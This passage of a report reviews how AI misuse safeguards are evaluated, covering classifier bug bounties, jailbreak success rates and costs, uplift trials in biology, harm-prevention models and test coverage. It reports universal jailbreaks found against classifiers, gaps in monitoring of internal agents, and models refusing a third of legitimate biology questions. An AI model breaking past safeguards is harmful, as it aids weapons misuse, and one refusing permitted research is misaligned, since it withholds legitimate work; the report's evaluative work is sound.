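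Participants had better information than most real attackers, though weaker incentives. They received a description of the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report but paid about $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 per estimated hour of work.

Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A program graded each answer against a list of key facts that an unguarded model typically provided, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Because participants were paid for reaching that score, they had little reason to seek better answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

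None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail given without safeguards, and nine contained answers to more than six. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. The hardest question to get answered was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than thirty, so a different choice of questions could have changed the verdict.

Two findings complicate this result. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading program, so some of the passing answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest, which makes the classifiers look better. One report also appeared to achieve a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it against the classifier. That is reasonable for judging the classifier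 alone, but a test of a working system should count it as a failure, because an attacker would still have received the text.

The version that survived the bounty also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. Anthropic then built an improved version to guard against requests about chemical weapons and tested it automatically on attacks that it had kept out of the training data. The guarded model blocked over 95 per cent of these attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and running costs rose by 23.7 per cent.

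The bounty hunters spent their thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of its traffic. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from the practical version, which no human red-teamer targeted in this study. A reader of the abstract could easily think both figures describe the same system.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic later had red-teamers attack more practical versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four of them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using eight questions instead of ten. They call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it answers more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and they look separately for universal jailbreaks that answer all eight.

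The "last generation" version uses the 2025 design, which has one classifier for requests and another for answers. The exchange classifier checks each answer together with the request that prompted it. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The production version replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

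| Version | Red-team attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large, but the fall in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from the 2025 paper. In their own comparison, however, the last generation's rate was only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate versions refused less than the production version.

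The evidence that the production version is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours. If the production version broke as often as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 breaks on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence for improvement because it treats attempts as independent, and attempts by the same person usually are not. Anthropic also tested the versions on different models, with different questions and bounty rules.

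The universal jailbreaks found in the last generation also matter for the 2025 result. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the prototype that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. After Anthropic set the same basic design to a tolerable refusal rate, red-teamers found four, after an average of 27 self-reported hours.

The table's zero for the two-stage version reflects only the bounty results. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who had only the bounty results would have wrongly concluded that there were none.

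### Success per attempt

Developers and testers report how hard a safeguard is to break as a success rate per attempt, hours of work or a sum of money. These measures have different implications for a real attacker.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a company that specialises in them, gives the chance that a single attempt gets through. The company keeps its test items private so that developers do not train on them, and it collects attacks through public competitions. These are its figures for three models that it added in November 2026:

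| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of 1.4 per cent per attempt would have an even chance of breaking the safeguard after about 50 attempts. At 6.2 per cent, it would take about 11. An attacker can send 50 messages in an afternoon, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection unless repeated attempts have consequences, such as the developer closing the attacker's account.

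Attempts are not independent in practice, as Gray Swan's own competition shows. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a group of models and broke them 157,308 times, or 2.8 per cent of the time. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had independently had a 2.8 per cent chance of success, practically everyone who sent that many would have succeeded, but only 1,179 participants did. Many of the others may have given up early. Still, the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, as one would expect if people reuse what works. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a novice or a skilled attacker will succeed, since the novice may never get through and the skilled attacker may get through almost at will.

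Break rates in that competition also varied by model, from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Rates from different testers can't be ranked together because the testers count breaks differently. Anthropic's production version had about 0.005 high-risk breaks per thousand attempts, counting only attacks that got answers to most of a set of questions. Gray Swan counts breaks attempt by attempt, and its rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 per cent. That rate is nearly 3,000 times as high, but it doesn't mean that Astra is 3,000 times weaker.

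### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The time it takes to find an attack is a closer measure of the effort an attacker needs. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. They found one for the earlier system in 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well.

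The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but results from two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and both come from one of the most heavily defended fields. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, says that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

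The institute reports that progress has been uneven. By the time of the report, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort developers put into their defences.

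An attack that takes an expert seven hours to find would probably take a novice much longer, as the institute expects. But if the first attacker publishes the method, the next one needs only minutes, as the ten-minute result illustrates. How much protection a long search time provides therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks published attacks, which tests of search time don't measure.

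These hours also measure something different from the hours in Anthropic's bounty. The institute's experts worked until they succeeded, so seven hours is how long they needed. Most of the bounty's hours ended without a universal jailbreak, so they give at best a lower limit on the time needed to find one.

### The price of a break

Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. It compares four flagship models under the same 1,500 attacks and expresses difficulty in dollars. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known components, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500.

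The test covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the testers screened each attack in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The testers tried attacks that passed both stages on the full set of 72 requests, and counted those that worked on at least 75 per cent as universal.

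| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Direct requests would not have revealed this difference, at least for chemical weapons and explosives. All four models refused almost every direct request that Timm and colleagues made in those two fields, so a bench test using such requests would have given them all nearly full marks. Yet attacks costing under $300 broke the safeguards of two of the models.

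A single score for a model can also hide improvements or declines in particular fields. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3.

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by presenting $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. Timm and colleagues count an attack as universal if it succeeds in just one field, and most of the ones they found at random succeeded in only one.

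Timm and colleagues' grading program probably undercounted successful attacks. In a check against 600 responses labelled by people, it wrongly credited 2.3 per cent of failed attacks and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. If it misses the same share of successes for the strongest attacks, an attack credited with success on 75 per cent of requests actually worked on about 98 per cent. They argue that this does not affect the ranking, which seems right given the size of the gaps, but it makes a count of zero less reassuring.

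A more important limit is that the attacks did not adapt to the target's responses. FAR.AI fixed all 1,500 in advance and left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run at this scale. The failures of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are still valid, since an adaptive attacker could use the same attacks. But the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show resistance only to combinations of known methods. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and warns that meeting it does not make a model secure.

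Even as a random sample, 1,000 attacks is small. The components allow more than 100 million combinations. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of these, or about 300,000, could work even though none of the 1,000 did.

A real attacker can choose whichever capable model costs least to break. In the invented example, 30 of the people whom the classifier blocked took their request to a rival. Raising the cost of breaking the developer's own model to $14,000 does little to stop those 30 if they can break another model for $58. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate, so the cheaper model may be less helpful than it appears. Estimating the harm prevented from the hours or dollars needed to break a model requires a separate risk model, such as the example safety case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

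### From "not broken" to "strong"

One working universal jailbreak proves that a control can fail. A failed search proves much less, because the attackers may simply have been weak.

How much a failed search shows depends on what the same attackers would have done to a poor control. Suppose that a control is equally likely to be strong or weak before the test, and that strong controls never break. If the team breaks 90 per cent of weak controls, a clean result raises the probability that this one is strong from 50 to 91 per cent. If the team breaks only 20 per cent of weak controls, the probability rises to just 56 per cent. The figures are invented, but they explain why a test should include a system that the team ought to be able to break. FAR.AI's comparison does this in effect. The attacks that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded hundreds of times elsewhere, so they were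 not feeble. (Anthropic had used FAR.AI to test earlier versions of its classifiers, so it may have already prepared for some of them.)

The objection about weak attackers is serious, and the results above support it. On Grok 4.5, 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77 per cent of those the red-teamer designed from the same components. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2 and 46 per cent. Skill therefore made more than a tenfold difference on both models. Anthropic's two-stage version withstood hundreds of thousands of attempts in a bounty, but better-equipped experts then broke it.

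Testers can replace the word "strong" with a bound on effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on Anthropic's production version. Applying the rule of three to hours instead of tests gives 95 per cent confidence that similar testers would find fewer than one per 580 hours or so. That is a long time for an amateur working alone, but an organised group could supply it with one person working for about 14 weeks. The bound assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a success, which is false if a few testers are far better than the rest. The people who took part may also not resemble the attackers in the threat model.

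Testers can also receive more help than an attacker would get. The participants in the 2025 bounty knew the architecture and learned which of their answers had passed. If they fail with those advantages, equally skilled people without them should fail too. This argument doesn't extend to more skilled attackers, because knowing how a system works does not give a newcomer a specialist's skill, and specialists may not keep testing for long at $20 an hour.

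Neither reply helps once the system changes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its safeguard test shift from day to day, and takes this as a sign that developers keep modifying the safeguards. The same model may also have different safeguards for different customers. For this reason, a technical report from the research group GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends that developers report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards in each major deployment, and explain how they reassess those safeguards. The report says there is no agreed way yet to judge whether safeguards are effective. Until there is, a buyer who reads that a model resisted 1,700 hours of attack should ask which version the testers attacked and whether it is the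 one on sale.

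## Estimates of how much harm a control prevents

A safeguard that takes 1,700 hours to break prevents nothing if nobody wants to break it, and very little if everyone who does can get the same help elsewhere. To estimate its effect on harm, an assessor has to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the control is there:

Harm prevented = expected harm without the control − expected harm with it

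The harm a control prevents is the expected harm without the control minus the expected harm with it. Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. The comparison is counterfactual because at most one of the two situations exists, so the assessor has to estimate the other from an experiment, a model, or records from before the developer introduced the control.

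Attack tests supply one input, the effort it takes to get past the control. The estimate also needs:

- how many people would try to cause the harm in a given period;
- how long they would persist before giving up;
- how much the AI model adds to their chance of success, compared with a search engine and a library;
- what substitutes they have, including other AI models;
- how quickly somebody would notice the misuse and stop it.

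An estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents can't exceed the harm the model would add without it. For example, if a chatbot is useless for making a weapon, even a perfect classifier prevents no weapons.

### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people a year seriously attempt some kind of attack, and that each success would do $1 billion of damage. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds with a search engine alone, compared with five in 1,000 with an unguarded chatbot. (All these figures are invented.) Expected damage is then $100 million a year without the chatbot and $500 million with it.

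The developer adds a classifier. Twenty of the 100 people persist until they break it, and get the chatbot's full help. The other 80 give up on the chatbot. Of these, 40 find a rival model that is just as useful, and 40 go back to the search engine. Sixty people now have the higher chance of success and 40 have the lower one, so expected damage is $300 million plus $40 million, or $340 million a year. The classifier prevents $160 million of expected damage a year, or 32 per cent.

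| Assumption | Damage prevented per year |
|---|---|
| As above: 20 people break the classifier, half of the rest switch to a rival | $160 million |
| Nobody breaks the classifier, half switch | $200 million |
| 20 break it, nobody switches | $320 million |
| 20 break it, 90 per cent of the rest switch | $32 million |

Making the classifier unbreakable adds only $40 million to the estimate, while the assumption about switching can change it tenfold. Red-teaming helps estimate how many people would break the classifier, but not how many would switch.

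Doubling either the number of attempts or the damage per success doubles every figure in the table, but the classifier still prevents 32 per cent of the damage and switching still matters most.

### The example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, shows how a developer could estimate how much harm an AI assistant's safeguards prevent. The developer and the numbers are hypothetical. The developer argues that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. The threat model covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

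**Measuring effort.** Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid red-teamers then try to get them answered, in any order they like, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant). Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty, based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks. It doesn't enforce the bans because that would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks.

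**Turning effort into risk.** The uplift model estimates how much the assistant adds to existing risk. Its basic formula is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist. Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success with no assistant. For the chance of success with an unguarded assistant, they also draw on tests of what the model can do.

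The formula represents the safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would have a 5 per cent chance of success after ten weeks, and getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another six. The novice now reaches 5 per cent after 16 weeks, and anyone who quits at week 12 has a lower chance than they would have had without the safeguards. Averaging the chance of success across people who keep trying for different lengths of time gives the risk with safeguards.

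Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, and compare that with T. The harm that the safeguards prevent is a different subtraction, the risk with the unguarded assistant minus the risk with the guarded one, but the same model supplies both. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, which looks like a misprint.)

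**Responding when the risk rises.** The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below T. Red-teamers keep working after release and may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers could. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the help. They acknowledge that one month is arbitrary and that the argument fails for harms that someone could cause within days.

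The structure is sound, but much of the evidence supporting it is labelled "expert assessment" in the safety case itself. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its six assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose conservative versions of them.

One of the six assumptions is that novices keep making the same requests to the same assistant and only take longer. This ignores substitutes, such as a search engine or a rival model. If novices never switched to one, a strong enough safeguard would leave them less likely to succeed than someone with no assistant at all. A developer could fix this by not letting the estimated chance of success fall below that of the best alternative, but it would then have to estimate how good that alternative is.

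### Trials of what the model adds

Researchers have measured the model's contribution in experiments with people. The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

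Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the group with models succeeded in growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that difference just missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

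The trial could not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced success or substantially increased it, but they probably did not increase it fivefold.

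The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several language models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with science and programming skills mostly did one task each in a single condition. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and over 17 per cent with the models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The abstract describes the models' users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

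An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave some beginners ChatGPT o1 and internet access, and others internet access only. It was too small to produce statistically significant results.

A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that manual skill, which a chatbot can't teach, explains only part of the gap between the two larger studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the task of assembling DNA. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the language-model group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both a correct combination and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, though Rodriguez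 and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

A developer therefore shouldn't use the 2025 result in an uplift model for a 2026 assistant. A repeat of the trial might not find more uplift, though, since people who get better advice may still fail at the lab work.

### The missing trial

These studies compare people who have a model with people who don't. A trial of a safeguard would need to compare people who have a guarded model with people who have the same model unguarded. Adding a group with only internet access would also show how much the unguarded model adds, which is the most the safeguard could remove. The same experiment could then show how much of that the safeguard does remove.

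No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to models with and without a safeguard. One obstacle is size, because a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a safeguard halves the success rate from 10 to 5 per cent. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory for eight weeks to test 153 people in total. Paid volunteers may also give up on a jailbreak sooner than someone who wants a weapon.

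Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their result bears on the most harm that classifiers could prevent, not on how much they do prevent. Zhang and colleagues' participants faced safeguards, and 89.6 per cent of those with language models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong for the study's design, because no group used the same models without safeguards, and the safeguards may never have been meant to block some of the benchmark questions.

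*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) is the closest study to a controlled comparison, but it had no human participants. Mahato sent biology questions to commercial models, passed the answers through additional filters, and separated the model providers' refusals from the filters' interventions. Two of six combinations of model and filter met the study's target of intervening more often on sensitive requests than on matched harmless ones without restricting too much legitimate work.

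Both combinations used Claude Opus, whose own refusals already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between sensitive and harmless requests. Adding the filters narrowed that gap by 4.3 points in one case and did not change it in the other. Without the accounting, both filters would have looked effective because they would have received credit for requests that never reached them. Mahato rightly makes no claim about biological risk, since a refusal on a benchmark does not show what a person would have done next.

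### Estimates from experts

Without trials, the remaining inputs are mostly judgement. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent when the experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell back to 0.4 per cent when they assumed that countermeasures were also in place.

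The countermeasures therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4 per cent figure can't be credited to jailbreak protection alone, because the package also included mandatory screening of DNA orders and a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models private. Because it assumes private weights, the estimate also leaves out one of the most obvious substitutes, a capable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

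Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk into parts. The model covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, and it has six inputs:

- how many people there are of each relevant type;
- what share of them could make the virus;
- what share the authorities would catch or stop;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
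- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti considers an AI system that enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps to plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the estimated annual chance that a synthesised virus causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. On these figures, a safeguard that removed all of the AI's help would prevent 12,000 expected deaths a year. But the 90 per cent interval for the estimate of 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

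### False precision

Critics of such models object that a formula makes guesses look like measurements. The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check some of the guesses. Before its results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast for the group with language models was 27 per cent, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 40 per cent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, forecast 16 per cent.

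The same people also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. A developer that feeds numbers like these into an uplift model learns very little from a result just below the threshold.

Defenders of explicit models reply that developers who use a pass mark make the same guesses without stating them. A developer that releases a model because its safeguards withstood 1,000 hours of attack has assumed that real attackers would give up sooner, and that those who gave up would not find the same help elsewhere. Writing these assumptions down lets other people dispute them. Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters enter their own figures, and their median for the AI-assisted case was 0.6 per cent a year instead of 1.0.

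Researchers can also use a model to find out where people think the bottleneck is. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if a future trial found that language models raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so the forecasters evidently expect laboratory skill to be one obstacle among several.

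The defenders are right about comparisons. In the invented example, a bad estimate of the number of attackers would not have hidden how much switching matters. Their case is weaker for absolute thresholds. Whether a risk lies below the threshold T depends on the number of attempts and the damage per success, which are among the hardest inputs to check. Righetti notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even with similar models.

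The usual remedy is to use cautious inputs, although Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens developers needlessly. Assuming too many attackers overstates the remaining risk, which is prudent when deciding whether to release a model, but it also overstates the harm that the safeguard prevents and so makes the safeguard look more effective than it is.

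### Harm that moves elsewhere

Attackers blocked by one model may move to another that is easier to break, as FAR.AI's tests suggested. None of the trials above reported how many people switch models after a refusal, though the invented example suggests this number may matter most.

Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals can push determined users towards other routes because they are easy to recognise. They suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better by wasting their time. The notebooks from the laboratory trial offer some support for this, since bad advice led novices to the wrong DNA fragments. But deliberately wrong answers would also mislead honest scientists, and 83 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' participants with language models tried to verify the models' answers.

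Substitutes can also undermine controls on access. Some developers of specialised biology software withhold part of their methods or data to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (UK AISI, 2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding the original protects much less than its developer supposes. Tests like this directly measure whether a substitute is available, which red-teaming the controlled product can't do.

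A single developer's safeguard can still prevent harm despite displacement. If the rival model in the invented example became useless to attackers, the same classifier would prevent $320 million of damage a year instead of $160 million. Each developer's control prevents more harm when the others have one too, so estimates made one product at a time can underestimate the benefit of a safeguard that the whole industry adopts.

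### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards also stop people from doing useful work. SecureBio points out that methods for making vaccines can also serve to engineer dangerous viruses, so a filter that blocks one use will often block the other. On a set of legitimate biology questions, Mahato found that two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, refused 33 and 32 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. (That does not show that they would answer dangerous questions as readily.)

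Because most people never ask a chatbot about viruses, the refusal rate across all traffic can be low, such as the 0.05 per cent for Anthropic's production classifiers, even if a control often refuses the few who do, some of whom are working on vaccines. Neither the example safety case nor Righetti's model subtracts the value of the work that safeguards prevent, so either could make a control look worthwhile when it does more harm than good.

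*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts for each category of biological risk, and give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions. Such access reduces the burden on legitimate research, but an attacker may be able to steal or borrow a researcher's account. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring these users to follow security practices of their own. An estimate of the harm prevented would then have to account for how well vetted researchers protect their accounts.

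## Measures of which scenarios have been tested

An estimate of how much harm a control prevents applies only to the scenarios covered by its tests. Developers can report this coverage as a percentage, but to interpret it, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of and whether it describes the tests or the control.

### Two meanings of coverage

Test coverage (how much of a list the testers have tried) can be high while control coverage (how much real use the control protects) is low, or the reverse. The invented classifier from the earlier example has twelve combinations of language and format. Suppose that the chat application carries 40 per cent of the traffic and the API carries the rest.

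| | High control coverage | Low control coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High test coverage | The classifier screens all traffic, and the developer has tested all twelve combinations | The developer has tested all twelve combinations, but the classifier runs only in the chat application |
| Low test coverage | The classifier screens all traffic, but the developer has tested only typed English | The classifier runs only in the chat application, and the developer has tested only typed English |

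Thorough tests of a classifier that runs only in the chat application give misleadingly good results. Suppose that recall is 96 per cent in all twelve combinations, that the chat application handles 40 per cent of traffic, and that harmful requests are spread evenly across all traffic. The classifier then catches 96 per cent of 40 per cent, or about 38 per cent, of all harmful requests.

The two kinds of gap also call for different responses. Where the control is not running, the developer knows it gives no protection and can extend it. Where nobody has tested the control, it may work perfectly or not at all, and only a test can show how well it works.

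Control coverage can be measured as a share of requests, users, products or agents, and the choice affects the result. A company may monitor 99 per cent of its agents' output and still leave out the few agents with permission to change its servers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, on the automated review of what a company's own agents have done, therefore recommends that companies report the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.

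As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about this kind of monitoring, and the figures GovAI describes measure detection. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial records of attacks, but not how many of those records pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every record that employees had flagged independently. GovAI rightly gives this little weight, since employees may notice only the obvious cases. However high its detection rate, a monitor cannot flag attacks in records it never receives.

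According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring at leading AI companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The finding comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. METR let the companies redact or anonymise information about themselves and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so it is hard to tell from the public report which company's monitoring is better.

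### Lists of risks

Test coverage is the fraction of items on a list that the testers tried. A figure such as "95 per cent coverage" is hard to interpret without the list.

One obvious list is a risk taxonomy, which sorts things that could go wrong into categories. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a way to turn a taxonomy into tests for AI agents. The method starts from the AI Risk Repository, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's collection of more than 1,600 risks. The developer lists everything the agent can do, matches each ability to risks in the repository, and enters the results in a register. For a hospital's diagnostic agent, access to patient records might lead to an entry for data leaks, with a scenario in which the agent includes identifiable details in a summary. The developer then writes a bank of 50 to 100 scenarios and runs them all.

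If every scenario exercised a different risk, 100 scenarios would cover about 6 per cent of the repository. Many risks in a general catalogue do not apply to a diagnostic agent, so the agent's own register is a more sensible denominator. But if the register has 60 entries, 60 scenarios are enough for 100 per cent coverage, even if the developer overlooked ten of the agent's abilities. A more careful developer would have more entries to test and may report a lower percentage.

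An entry in a taxonomy also counts as covered once a single scenario has been tested. Hostile instructions planted in text are one entry, although people can word them in countless ways. The 5.7 million messages in Gray Swan's public competition might therefore cover only a handful of entries.

*RACC* (2026) identifies patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to safety-related concepts, and measures how many of those concepts a set of prompts covers, singly and in combination. The list of concepts therefore doesn't depend on a developer remembering them all. However, a harmful request may get past the model's trained refusal because it doesn't activate these concepts, and the measure may miss the request for the same reason.

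Researchers used to measure a test set's coverage by how many of a network's artificial neurons it activated, assuming that more was better. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, cites evidence that activating more neurons does not reliably find more defects. It therefore evaluates test sets by the failures they expose, which is a sound precaution for any new measure of coverage.

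### Pairs of attack and safeguard

Attacks on agents can arrive through a web page, a tool's description or a planted entry in the agent's memory, and each route may need its own safeguard. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts coverage in pairs of one attack and one safeguard. It reviews 98 sources, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports, with a cutoff of July 2026. It identifies 284 attacks, 452 safeguards, and 660 pairs in which a source explicitly links the safeguard to the attack.

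For each pair, they recorded whether anyone had tested the safeguard against that attack and, if so, how well it worked. A "strong" rating means the safeguard deals with the attack's core mechanism and leaves the attack little chance of success under the test conditions.

| Rating | Pairs | Share of the 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 | 5% |
| Partial | 107 | 16% |
| Limited | 139 | 21% |
| Not evaluated | 382 | 58% |

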